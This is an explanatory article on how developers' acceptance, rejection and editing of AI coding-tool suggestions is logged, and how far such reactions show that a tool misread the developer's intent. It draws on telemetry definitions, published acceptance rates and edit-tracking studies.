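# Developer edits and rejections of AI-generated code as evidence of misread intent

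## What a rejected or edited suggestion can reveal

AI coding tools use a large language model to write or change source code for software developers. A developer may keep the code as it is, reject it, delete it an hour later, rewrite half of it, or ask again in different words. Many of these reactions are logged. The companies that sell the tools and the researchers who study them use the logs to judge whether a tool produced what the developer wanted.

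GitHub, which makes the coding tool Copilot, advises its customers that a high acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful". A rejection is sometimes a sign that the tool misunderstood what the developer wanted, but developers also reject code for many other reasons, and they keep code they would have rejected if they had looked more closely.

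Two questions remain. Which gaps between what developers ask for and what they want recur, and how much does a rejection or an edit prove about such a gap? The first answer depends on the second, because much of the evidence about these gaps consists of developers' reactions to suggestions.

*Intent* is what the developer wants from the code, including anything they left unstated. The *request* is the input the tool receives, which may be a typed prompt, a comment in the code, a bug report, or only the code around the cursor.

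### Three kinds of tool

An inline completion is code that appears at the cursor while the developer types, without the developer having to ask for it. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, the tool sends the model the code around the cursor, snippets from other open tabs, and the recent edit history. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists the file's name and type. A developer can steer the result with a code comment such as "use recursion", but without a comment the request may not describe the goal. The developer then accepts all or part of the suggestion, dismisses it, or keeps typing.

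VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, labels these endings Accepted, Rejected or Ignored. In its interface definition, Accepted and Rejected mean the user took an explicit action, and Ignored covers everything else. An Ignored entry can also record whether another suggestion replaced the ignored one and whether what the user typed differed from it, but the definition has no field for the user's reason.

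A chat assistant starts from a request that the developer has typed. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the tool adds context from open files, the repository (the project's store of code and its history), the conversation so far and, if the project has one, a file of standing instructions. Developers can send follow-up messages, so a transcript may contain their own account of what went wrong. Acceptance is harder to count in chat than in the editor. GitHub counts an acceptance when the developer clicks a button to apply, insert or copy the code, but not when they select the same code and press Ctrl+C, so its figures don't distinguish a developer who copied the whole answer by keyboard from one who discarded it.

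A coding agent takes on a whole task, reading the project, editing files and running commands over many steps. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that starts from a prompt or an issue (a written bug report or feature request), works in its own temporary environment, runs the project's tests and can submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change for people to review before it joins the project. Such an agent has far more information than an inline completion tool does, but by default it can reach context only in the one repository. GitHub also warns that once a developer has assigned the agent an issue, it doesn't receive later comments on that issue, so any later clarification has to go into the pull request.

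Other agents run on the developer's own machine and may ask permission before they change a file. Anthropic's Claude Code logs each such decision as "accept" or "reject", along with its source. The source matters because, according to Anthropic's documentation, an accept can come from a rule in the settings, with no person looking at the edit, and a developer who dismisses the permission request without answering it is logged as rejecting the edit. Versions before 2.1.216 also logged some technical failures of the permission request as rejections by the user. Claude Code redacts the developer's prompt by default, so an analyst with only this log may see that someone rejected an edit but not what they had asked for.

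Telemetry, the automatic logs of what users do in a tool, records some reactions well and others hardly at all. To find the rest, an analyst has to look in transcripts, file histories or pull requests.

| Reaction | What the developer does | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Takes all or part of the code | Telemetry |
| Ignore | Types on, or moves to something else | Telemetry, for inline completions |
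| Reject | Dismisses a completion or refuses an agent's edit | Telemetry |
| Edit | Keeps the code but changes it | Later versions of the file |
| Delete | Removes code after accepting it | Later versions of the file |
| Re-prompt | Asks again for the same piece of work | Chat or agent transcript |
| Correct | Tells the tool that the output is wrong or has failed (also called pushback) | Transcript, or comments on a pull request |
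| Close | Ends a pull request without merging it | Pull request history |

A closed pull request doesn't by itself explain why the developer closed it. GitHub's usage reports count the pull requests that its agent created and those that developers merged, but they have no field for the reason a pull request was closed.

### One discarded suggestion, several causes

Take an invented case. A developer at an online shop is building a page that lists customers, and each customer record has a first name and a surname. The developer types the comment "sort the customers by name". A completion appears underneath, and the developer types something else. VS Code would label the suggestion Ignored and note that the typing disagreed with it. Any of the following could lie behind that entry:

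- The tool suggested a sort by first name, and the developer meant surname.
- The tool suggested a sort by surname, which was right, but the developer saw that the line would crash on any customer whose surname is missing.
- The line would have worked. The project, however, has its own function for sorting people, which copes with accents and with prefixes such as "van der", and everyone on the team uses it.
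- The developer was already halfway through an equivalent line when the suggestion came up, and finished it.
- The line was exactly what the developer had asked for. On reading it, they realised that the page would be more useful with the most recent buyers at the top.

If the developer had explicitly dismissed the suggestion, the label would have been Rejected, but the cause would be no clearer. The developer could also dismiss a chat answer or a pull request, for most of the same reasons.

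Only the first-name sort is plainly a case of *misread intent*, in which the tool acts on an interpretation of the request that the developer did not mean. The misreading can be reasonable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the developer wanted explicit navigation from page to page. The misreading arose from an *underspecified request*, one that several different programs would satisfy, not all of them acceptable to the developer.

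The line that crashes is *faulty code*. The tool attempted the right task but did it badly, so a more careful request for a surname sort might not have helped.

If the comment had read "sort the customers by surname" and the tool had still sorted by first name, the output and the developer's reaction would be the same as in the misreading. But the error would be an *instruction violation*, because the tool broke an explicit instruction. Tang and colleagues build this difference into their method by separating instructions, which developers state, from intentions, which are what they actually want. Adding detail can help when the tool misread what the developer meant, but it helps little when a clear instruction had no effect.

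The team's sorting function is harder to classify. It is certainly a mismatch, meaning any gap between the output and what the developer wanted (some papers call this "misalignment"), and the gap does concern something the request left out. But the tool interpreted "by name" correctly. It seems best to treat such a *project convention*, a local rule or habit of the codebase, as a separate cause, because the tool could learn it from the existing code but not from the request.

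In the two remaining cases, the tool did nothing wrong. The suggestion that arrived in mid-line was badly timed but perhaps had no other defect. The developer who decided to put recent buyers on top had a *changed goal*, meaning that what they wanted changed between their request and their reaction.

Edits carry more information than rejections. If the developer had accepted the first-name version and then replaced `first_name` with `last_name`, the edit would show which part of the code was at issue. It would still fit two of the explanations, because the developer may have wanted first names until they saw them on the page. And because the developer accepted the suggestion before editing it, the acceptance rate would count it as a success even if it came from a misreading.

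A chat message can clarify a developer's intent when an edit does not. An analyst can learn nearly everything about that intent from "No, by surname," very little from "Wrong," and nothing when the developer silently fixes the line by hand. For this reason, Tang and colleagues, who work from conversation logs, exclude silent rejections and direct edits from their study.

The opposite error occurs when the code is wrong and the developer keeps it. Suppose the developer tests the first-name sort on three customers, Ann Baker, Carl Dunn and Eve Fox, who come out in the same order whichever name the code uses. The developer accepts the code, the page goes live, and the developer looks satisfied in the log. This is *silent acceptance*, which means keeping code that does not match one's intent without any recorded objection, whether or not one notices the mismatch. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent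 Formalization* that language models make this easy, because their code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests while still departing from what the user meant, and because developers increasingly accept it with little or no review. GitHub itself cautions that valid-looking code may not reflect the developer's intent, which makes it hard to treat a high acceptance rate as proof of relevance.

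### Why requests leave things out

Almost any request is ambiguous in some way, so the developer in the example shouldn't be blamed for writing "name" when they meant "surname". Lahiri uses a request that looks even simpler, to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both are fair readings. A test with the expected output would decide between them, but the developer has to notice the ambiguity before they would think to write that test.

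People can understand sentences like these because they rarely rely on the words alone. Pragmatics, a branch of linguistics, studies how speakers convey more than their words encode. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) applies this idea to programming requests and identifies three sources of ambiguity: underspecification, presupposition and vagueness. The sorting request has at least two of them. "Name" is underspecified, and "the customers" presupposes that the project has only one list of customers the developer could mean. A colleague who had seen the page and heard the team talk about it would probably interpret both correctly, and could ask if in doubt.

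A developer and an AI tool have to build that common ground as they work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes this process by drawing on 1991 work by Clark and Brennan. The user has to express intent, context or constraints, while the agent has to infer unspoken goals, state its assumptions and signal where it is unsure. *Programming by Chat* (2026) quotes the message "Nope, still gray" from a real session. The message is a precise bug report to anyone who can see the screen and the previous attempt, but close to meaningless without that context.

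Leaving things out is also a sensible way to save effort, since a request that fixed every detail of the program's behaviour would be about as long as the program and as much work to write. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss this habit among developers who write standing prompts for applications built on language models. They define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They argue that people write such prompts expecting the model to fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would. Some requirements are also easy to overlook. One may apply only under certain conditions, as with the customer who has no surname. Another may matter a great deal but be violated so rarely that a handful of trials never exposes it, and some violations are hard to recognise even on the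 screen.

The other reason is that developers often do not know what they want until they see something they don't want. Yang and colleagues describe a cycle in which people write a short prompt, look at the output, notice that it breaks an expectation they had not written down, and add an instruction. Tang and colleagues likewise describe developers who refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction once the agent has produced something.

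This complicates the definitions above, especially the distinction between misread intent and a changed goal. Suppose the developer had never thought about which name to sort by, saw a list sorted by first name, and disliked it. Did the tool misread an existing intent, or did the output create one? A workable test is to imagine asking the developer beforehand, "first name or surname?" If they would have answered "surname" without hesitation, the intent existed and the request failed to express it, but if they would have had no preference, the goal formed later. The recent buyers at the top of the page are a clearer case, since nobody could have got that answer by asking about names.

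Ordinary logs do not contain the answer to that imagined question. Lahiri points out that intent exists only in the user's head, so only the user can say whether a specification is correct. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes the same problem in telemetry. It regards the match between a suggestion and the developer's ultimate intent as the most critical factor in acceptance, but this match is unobservable when the tool generates the code. Researchers have to infer it from what the developer did next.

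## Acceptance and rejection of inline completions

An inline completion involves no conversation, so researchers mostly rely on counts of what developers did with it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) explain how their employer, GitHub, counted these actions for Copilot. Their figures cover four weeks in February and March 2022 and 2,047 Copilot users who had also answered a survey.

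### The completion funnel

The count starts with an *opportunity*, a moment when simple rules in the editor and the Copilot plugin indicate that a completion might be appropriate. One rule is that the cursor must not be in the middle of a word. The average user had 13,085 opportunities over the four weeks.

Copilot then requests a completion from the model. It abandons the request if the developer moves on before the completion is ready, and otherwise applies further rules to determine how much of the completion to display. Displayed completions count as *shown*, and the average user saw 1,872 of them.

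Of these, the average user accepted 504. The plugin then checked the file at set times to see whether the accepted code was still there. After 30 seconds, 329 of the completions were unchanged. After 600 seconds, 241 were unchanged and another 141 were still there with light edits.

Developers accepted 27% of the completions they were shown. They accepted a completion at less than 4% of all opportunities, but that figure is a poor measure of their judgement because Copilot usually displayed nothing for them to judge.

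The survey asked the same people how productive they felt with Copilot. Acceptance rate predicted their answers better than any other measure, including how much accepted code survived. But the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a completion that serves as "a useful template to tinker with" may be worth as much as a perfectly correct but obvious line. If so, developers sometimes accept code they already know is not what they meant.

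### What counts as shown, and what counts as rejected

The same code and developer decisions can produce different acceptance rates, depending on which suggestions the analyst counts. Suppose a tool displays 400 suggestions in a week and the developer accepts 55, a rate of 13.75%. If the analyst leaves out 150 suggestions that vanished almost at once because the developer kept typing, the rate is 55 out of 250, or 22%. If the analyst instead adds to the original 400 another 600 suggestions that the model generated but the editor never displayed, the rate is 5.5%.

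In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) studied CodeCompose, Meta's internal tool, after its release to the company's developers in spring 2023. They calculated its acceptance rate using only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, because a developer needs a chance to see and understand a suggestion. This suits the question of intent quite well, since developers can't object to an interpretation they haven't read. But the minimum may also exclude suggestions that a quick reader saw were wrong.

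De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that only 31% of the completions generated by the model at JetBrains, which makes code editors, appeared on the screen. Developers accepted about 31% of those, so fewer than one in ten generated completions ended up in the code.

Definitions of rejection vary as well. JetBrains counts a suggestion as cancelled when the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, and as ignored when the developer keeps typing. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer asks for another one or does nothing for 30 seconds, even if the developer spends that time reading documentation.

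### Published acceptance rates

Rates from different tools are also hard to compare because the tools do different jobs. Ansible Lightspeed, made by Red Hat, writes configuration code for IT systems. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer types a description of a task in plain language and then presses Enter to get a suggestion, so the developer has asked for the code and said what it is for. The published rate also leaves out everyone who used the service on only one day.

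Newer tools often predict the next edit, which may change existing code or be some distance from the cursor. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the acceptance rate of one such tool at ByteDance, excluding suggestions that users rejected after too short a display. For another tool, *NES* (2025) reports "equivalent" acceptance rates of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for edit locations. These are the raw rates, about 24% and 28%, multiplied by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion. *Smart Paste* (2025) describes a narrower Google feature that corrects code a developer has just pasted.

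| Tool | Date | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Early 2022 | 27% | Completions shown to survey respondents |
| Meta CodeCompose | 2023 | 22% | Displayed for at least 750 milliseconds |
| Ansible Lightspeed | 2023–24 | 65.9% | Requested in words, returning users only |
| NES | Published 2025 | About 24% and 28% | Raw rates, recalculated |
| Google Smart Paste | Published 2025 | 35%, 45% and 49% | Fixes to pasted code, in three editors |
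| JetBrains cloud completion | Published 2026 | About 31% | Completions shown |
| ByteDance next-edit tool | Published 2026 | 23.8% and 24.0% | Two models, very short displays left out |

Recent acceptance rates for general-purpose tools are close to Copilot's in 2022, even though models became far more capable between 2022 and 2026. The table compares different companies' tools, so it does not show a trend, but it suggests that acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well models understand developers. Perhaps companies use better models to attempt harder suggestions.

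The Smart Paste figures come from one feature in three editors. The rate was lowest in a notebook editor, and the feature's developers think this is partly because changes that add or remove lines are hard to display there. The users and their tasks also differed between editors, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Randomised tests on Copilot give firmer evidence that the way suggestions are displayed affects whether developers accept or dismiss them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's own teams, gives only relative changes and no overall acceptance rate, but in several of its tests all users had the same model. In one test, the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in a different visual form. Explicit dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, while acceptances did not change significantly. Another test made some users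 wait for the complete suggestion, although Copilot normally displays the first part as soon as it arrives. These users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions.

The model inferred intent equally well in both groups, but an analyst who treated each dismissal as a sign of misread intent would have concluded that the first change made the tool much better at inferring it.

### Predicting the decision before the suggestion appears

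Developers' habits also affect the acceptance rate. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The rate depended on whether the developer usually worked at that time, and the hour itself had little effect. For example, someone who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when working on a Saturday.

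Two later studies went much further and predicted acceptance without using the content of the suggestion. They are the most serious challenge to treating a rejection as a sign of misread intent, because if habit and timing determine a developer's decision before they see the suggestion, its content would seem to have little effect.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* uses 66,329 interactions logged over six months from 113 developers working on 12 projects at a large technology company. The researchers began with about fifty measurements and kept 12 that differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions and did not largely duplicate one another. Eleven of these summarise the recent history of a developer or a project, such as the share of past suggestions accepted, their usual length and the time between them, and the twelfth is the version of the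 code editor. The researchers trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the data to predict the probability of acceptance from these 12 values, then tested it on the rest.

The network correctly predicted whether developers would accept or reject a suggestion 97.3% of the time. But developers accepted only about 9.5% of the suggestions in the test data, a figure calculated from the published results, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90.5% of the time. On a fairer test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where the always-reject program would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%.

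The most useful measurement was the editor version. Without it, accuracy on the original test data fell to 89.9%, slightly below that of always predicting rejection. The other measurements were still informative, since accuracy on the balanced data was 82.6%. Developers presumably don't check a version number before accepting or rejecting code, so the version must be a proxy for something else.

At this company, newer editor versions tended to come with newer models, and developers accepted more suggestions in the older versions. The company attributes this to the model's training data falling behind the software libraries developers were using, which made its suggestions less relevant. If that is right, editor version was the strongest predictor in the study because it was a rough measure of the suggestions' content. Editor version could also reflect the date, the team or a change in how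 the company recorded events, and the study can't separate these explanations.

The developer's past acceptance ratio came second. This ratio may reflect the content of the suggestions as well as the developer's habits. For example, two developers might each see 100 suggestions and accept exactly the ones that match what they want. One builds ordinary web forms, which the model handles well, and accepts 40, while the other works in an obscure in-house language and accepts 5. Someone who knew only their past ratios could predict that the first developer was eight times as likely to accept a suggestion, even though each decision depended only on the suggestion's content.

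### Could the measurements contain the answer?

However, names alone could not produce the accuracy in the study. Both imagined developers reject most suggestions, so a forecaster with only their names would always predict rejection and miss every acceptance. The network identified 86% of the accepted suggestions, and 86% of its predictions of acceptance were right. It used measurements that barely differ between two suggestions that the same developer sees in the same hour.

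This could happen if acceptances came in blocks, with some developers accepting nearly everything in certain weeks and almost nothing in others. It could also happen if a developer's acceptance ratio included their response to the suggestion in question. The researchers say that they calculated a developer's history over seven days, but they also define the acceptance ratio as an average "in all logs for a developer", and they do not state that the seven days ended before the suggestion.

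If the past acceptance ratio included the suggestion being predicted, it would leak the outcome to the network. For a developer who saw only one suggestion that week, the ratio would be 1 if the developer accepted it and 0 if not, so the network would only have to copy the number. The leak would be weaker if the developer saw more suggestions that week. Training on earlier data and testing on later data would not prevent it, because the ratios for the later suggestions would still include the outcomes that the network was supposed to predict.

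The calculation may be correct and only the description imprecise. But the measurements contain so little information about each suggestion that an accuracy this high should be checked before it is used to support a theory of developer behaviour.

The study also doesn't compare its predictor with one that takes the code as input. The researchers tested a large language model on the same task, but gave it only the same 12 measurements, not the suggestion. Accepted suggestions were not clearly more similar than rejected ones to the code just before the cursor. This similarity is weak evidence of intent, though, because a developer usually wants the next step rather than a repeat of the last one.

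### A filter that watches the developer

Al Awad and colleagues tested their predictor on developers at work, using a completion tool they had built for an academic research centre. Nine developers there used the tool enough to provide useful data. Before each request to the language model, the predictor, a small classifier, estimated the chance that the developer would accept the result. It used signals such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands, open files and recent acceptances. If the estimate was 10% or lower, the tool cancelled the request and the developer saw no completion.

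The researchers' statement that the filter never inspects code or prompts is nearly true. The classifier did not receive the text of either, but its inputs included a complexity score that the tool calculated from the surrounding code, and the number of errors and warnings. The strongest predictor was the developer's recent acceptance ratio, which was the second strongest in the other study, after the editor version.

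Before the filter, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the tool received 2,190 requests and cancelled 768 of them. Developers accepted suggestions for 486 of the remaining 1,422 requests, or 34.2%.

The filter can't account for all of this rise. In a test on stored data, it removed 41.6% of the suggestions that developers rejected and 3.5% of those they accepted. At those rates, every 100 requests in the earlier period would have left about 18 acceptances among 65 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 27%, below the observed 34%.

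The number of acceptances supports the same conclusion. Cancelling requests can remove suggestions that developers would have rejected, but it can't by itself create new acceptances. Acceptances per request, counting cancelled requests, rose from 18.4% to 22.2%. Fewer interruptions may have made the developers more receptive. But the study compared two periods and did not assign people to groups at random, so the developers may also have grown used to the tool or moved on to easier tasks.

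The remaining evidence is the test on stored data, in which developers had rejected about 98% of the suggestions that the filter would have cancelled. The researchers split this data at random, so events from the same session could appear in both the training and test portions, which probably inflates the result somewhat. Even so, at some moments developers reject almost any suggestion, and a rejection at such a moment is weak evidence that the tool misread their intent.

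A rejection is still some evidence of misread intent, because the behaviour that predicts it can also predict when the suggestion will be wrong. Fast, unbroken typing predicted rejection in the classifier, and Al Awad and colleagues interpret this as a developer who is concentrating and doesn't want to be disturbed. But a developer typing fast may also have a very specific line in mind, which the model is less likely to guess. Frequent use of help and automatic fixes also predicted rejection, which could mean that the developer was overloaded, or that the task was hard and the suggestions were bad.

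### Evidence that content matters

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* cites earlier findings that one of the strongest predictors of acceptance is how closely a suggestion resembles the code the developer eventually writes. This is partly circular, since a developer who accepts a suggestion will usually end up with similar code.

JetBrains has better evidence, from randomised tests of two kinds of predictor. De Moor and colleagues built a *trigger*, which determines whether to request a completion, and a *filter*, which determines whether to display a generated completion. The trigger can use only information available before the request, such as typing speed, while the filter can also use measurements of the completion itself.

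Adding the filter produced a relative increase in the acceptance rate of 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. Adding the trigger raised the rate by 2.7%. Because the filter uses information about the completion, its large effect suggests that acceptance depends substantially on the completion itself, as well as on behaviour and timing.

The comparison is imperfect because both groups in the trigger test already had the filter, which had probably removed many suggestions that the trigger would otherwise have caught. The filter tests were also small, with 157 to 278 developers per language, against about 3,500 in the trigger test. Even so, 2.7% in a large randomised test is far below the near doubling that Al Awad and colleagues saw with nine people, and it makes a purely behavioural account of rejection hard to believe.

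The filter's success does not show how often the hidden completions had misread the developer's intent. JetBrains combined the filter with fixed rules that blocked, among other things, code that would not compile, which is faulty whatever the developer wanted.

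## Edits made after a suggestion is accepted

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) presents DECODE, a dataset for studying what developers change after they accept a suggestion. It contains 5,831 edit histories from 1,141 developers, and each history follows one accepted completion through later versions of the file.

### How DECODE records an edit

The developers used a VS Code extension that offered completions from 20 language models. Whenever a developer paused for one second, the extension saved a snapshot of the file. Liang and colleagues discarded snapshots taken within ten seconds of the previous one, so a mistake the developer corrected immediately usually left no separate record.

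The researchers then had to find the completion in later snapshots, where the developer might have changed the code around it. They looked for files whose opening lines resembled those of the file where the developer had accepted it. They compared each snapshot with the one before it, using the comparison tool in the version-control program Git, and traced the changed lines back to the completion. This reduced 6.5 million lines of code to about 772,000.

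The last filter was CodeBERTScore, which measures the similarity of two pieces of code using a language model's numerical representations of them. Liang and colleagues kept versions that scored at least 0.68 against the original completion. They also kept versions that scored zero, so that completions developers had deleted entirely stayed in the data. After cleaning, 53,614 before-and-after pairs remained.

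In a manual check of 125 pairs, the method had detected 94.7% of the edits. But the similarity filter probably removes some of the most interesting cases. If a completion solves the wrong problem and the developer rewrites it line by line, the filter drops the edit once the new code no longer resembles the old, although a misreading might cause just this kind of edit.

### What developers did with accepted code

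Most edits came early, and their volume fell steeply after the first 15 minutes. By then developers had abandoned 31% of the completions. Of the first edits, 21% removed the completion. At the end of a history, developers had mostly kept either nearly all of a completion or nearly none of it. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers expect generated code to be usable almost immediately and otherwise delete it.

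The similarity filter may exaggerate this split, because it drops heavy rewrites and keeps deletions. However, developers using other tools discard comparable amounts of accepted code. For Ansible Lightspeed, Sahoo and colleagues found that developers deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted and heavily edited another 7%, changing at least half of each one.

Removal isn't always final. Liang and colleagues kept 4,710 DECODE histories after excluding those that ended with no code, which means only about 19% ended that way. Removal may be more common than empty endings partly because "removing" includes commenting code out, which leaves the text in place. Developers also sometimes bring back code they have deleted.

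Acceptance may have meant something unusual in this extension too. Liang and colleagues do not name the extension, but *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probably describes it, since the two teams share members and the same model names appear in both papers. Copilot Arena shows two completions, and the developer accepts one or keeps typing. Accepting one may therefore mean only that it was the better of the two. The extension reveals which models wrote the completions after the developer accepts one, so a curious developer might accept a completion to see the names and then delete it.

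Liang and colleagues sorted the edits into four types:

| Edit type | Share of snapshots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed functionality | 56% | Adding a method or changing the program's logic |
| Improved quality | 14% | Adding a missing bracket or a comment |
| Customised | 10% | Renaming `output` to `output_list` |
| Removed | 9% | Deleting the completion or commenting it out |

The shares add up to 89%. The remaining 11% are probably snapshots in which the lines turned out to be unchanged, since the labelling scheme had a category for those.

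These percentages are shares of snapshots, and some completions have far more snapshots than others. The median history has four, but the longest has 424. If three developers immediately delete their completions and seven others each build on theirs over nine snapshots, removals make up 30% of the outcomes but less than 5% of the snapshots. This helps explain why removals account for 9% of snapshots but 21% of first edits. The 56% for changed functionality also gives extra weight to completions that developers kept and worked on for a long time.

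### Which edits could point to a misreading

Functional edits often extend a correct suggestion, so they are weaker evidence of misread intent than they first appear. In the online shop, suppose the developer accepts a correct sort by surname and then adds a line to leave out customers who have closed their accounts. The new line changes the program's behaviour, so it counts as a functional edit, but the developer has only gone on to the next step.

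Several findings suggest much of the 56% is work of this kind. Removals came 24 minutes after acceptance on average, quality improvements after 28 minutes and customisation after 49, with functional changes later still. A developer who saw that the tool had misread the task would probably correct the code sooner. But a few very long histories can raise these averages, and developers notice some misreadings only when they run the program.

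Edits were also somewhat more common at the beginning and end of a completion, where developers join it to existing code or extend it. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), based on two groups of ten people using Amazon's completion tool, identifies incremental refinement of code as one of four patterns of behaviour. Developers who work this way edit code as a normal part of writing a program.

The choice of model made little difference to how developers edited accepted suggestions. Liang and colleagues found a Cramér's V of 0.05 between model and edit type, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). The model also explained less than 1% of the variation in how much code developers kept or added. Yet the models ranged from the small GPT-4o mini to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one would expect a stronger model to misread developers less often.

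Most edits may therefore reflect how developers work, or the misreadings may have come from information missing from the request, which no model could have supplied. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so the finding may not hold for the models developers use now.

The labelling scheme makes misreadings harder to find because it scatters them across the types. The researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, label the edits, and its labels matched those of human raters on 94% of a sample. They told it to label changes to names and values as customisation. Replacing `first_name` with `last_name` would therefore probably count as customisation, although it corrects the clearest misreading in the shop example. So would changing an age limit from 18 to 21, which alters who gets in. They also told it to favour changed functionality when a line was ambiguous, which probably inflates the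 share of edits given that label.

Only some customisations suggest that the tool misread the developer's intent. Sahoo and colleagues found that most small edits to Lightspeed's suggestions changed only values, such as variable names, numbers and text. They point out that a model may struggle to predict these values from a task description and the preceding code. Such an edit is good evidence that the request lacked information, but not that the tool misread it. For example, a developer who accepts code with an invented server address may already plan to fill in the real one.

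Quality improvements are weaker evidence, since a missing bracket is simply faulty code and a new comment may not correct anything.

Removals are hard to interpret for the same reasons as rejections. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some developers accept a suggestion because the grey preview text is hard to read, and delete it after a closer look. Such a deletion is a late rejection. Other developers may be trying out several prompts and discarding the answers.

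Early edits that replace part of an accepted completion are probably the best signs of misread intent. Later edits that add lines after the completion are more likely to be the developer's next step. The published shares of edited completions do not distinguish between the two.

Even for an early replacement, an analyst would have to work out what the developer had requested. In DECODE, 697 of the completions followed a plain-language comment and the other 5,134 (88%) followed only code, so most of these edits have no written request to compare with the result.

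### Measuring the size of an edit

Many studies and tools measure the size of an edit but not its purpose. The crudest measure is a count of deletions. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares logs from October 2022 to October 2024 for 400 regular users of JetBrains' AI assistant and 400 people who never used it. Monthly deletions per person, including backspaces and undo commands, grew by about 102 each month among the AI users and by 7.6 among the others.

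But the AI users' typing also grew faster, by 587 characters a month compared with 75 for the others. For every 100 extra characters typed, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and the others made about 10, a much smaller difference. The logs do not separate deleted AI code from a developer's own typing mistakes, and people who chose to use the assistant may have worked differently even without it.

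Edit distance is more precise because it compares two versions of the same code. The usual form, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "cat" to "cart" takes one insertion, and changing "cat" to "dog" takes three substitutions.

A small edit can matter a great deal. If a developer changes `age > 18` to `age >= 18`, the edit distance is one, but the program now admits people who are exactly 18. Replacing `first_name` with `last_name` has an edit distance of three.

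A large edit can also change nothing about how the program runs. This code adds up some prices and rounds the total:

```
n = 0
for p in prices:
    n += p
n = round(n, 2)
```

Suppose the developer renames the variable `n` to `total`. Each replacement takes one substitution and four insertions, and the name appears four times, so the edit distance is 20. That is twenty times the distance for the change to the age limit, even though the program produces the same result as before.

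To compare edits to long and short completions, analysts usually divide the distance by the length of the code, using either the original or the edited version. The four lines above contain 49 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, and the renamed version contains 65, so the distance is 41% of the original length and 31% of the edited length.

### Where to draw the line

That choice could decide whether the renamed code counts as "mostly unchanged" in Copilot's telemetry, where the limit is a Levenshtein distance of 33%. Ziegler and colleagues introduced this category because a large completion that needs a few edits might still be useful. Including mostly unchanged completions raises the share of accepted completions that survived ten minutes from about 48% to 76%, so the measured success rate depends heavily on how much editing the analyst allows.

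For Lightspeed, Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter measure than the acceptance rate, called *strong acceptance*. It counts a suggestion only if the developer accepts it, does not delete it afterwards, edits less than 50% of it, and leaves the module name unchanged. In Ansible, the module is the component that carries out a task, and the rest of the suggestion depends on it. Using this measure lowers Lightspeed's rate from 65.9% to 49.1%. Sahoo and colleagues feel that it is closer to what users would call accepted, which is plausible, but they offer no test of this.

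Of the suggestions that developers initially accepted, 74% passed the strong acceptance test, close to Copilot's 76%. This doesn't mean the two tools understood developers equally well, because Copilot's figure describes the code after ten minutes, while strong acceptance has no time limit. The 50% also comes from a different calculation, which finds the longest stretch the two versions share and then looks for further matches on either side of it.

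Other companies record the amount of change without setting a threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logs the percentage of AI-generated code that a user has modified. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company now also tries to increase the number of characters that developers accept and keep, after finding that a focus on acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions.

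Retained characters are a better guide to how much code survives, but not to whether the code was right. When a developer corrects `age > 18` to `age >= 18`, every character of the original remains. DECODE's measure of how much AI code remains has the same weakness. It subtracts only the characters that the developer removed or replaced, so it would count the corrected line as 100% retained.

### Comparing code as code

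A better comparison would parse the code and compare its parts, such as variables, conditions and function calls, instead of its characters. It could then match `n` and `total` as the same variable under two names and treat the renaming as no change in behaviour. It would also identify `>=` as a change to a condition, which an analyst could weigh more heavily than a change to a comment.

Strong acceptance partly does this by giving special importance to the module name, but it also treats suggestions with some harmless edits as rejected. Developers changed the module in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 346 of those (20%), they only shortened the module's full name, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`. Both names refer to the same module, and developers often left the rest of the suggestion almost unchanged. In another 336 cases, developers switched to a different module that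 could do a similar job.

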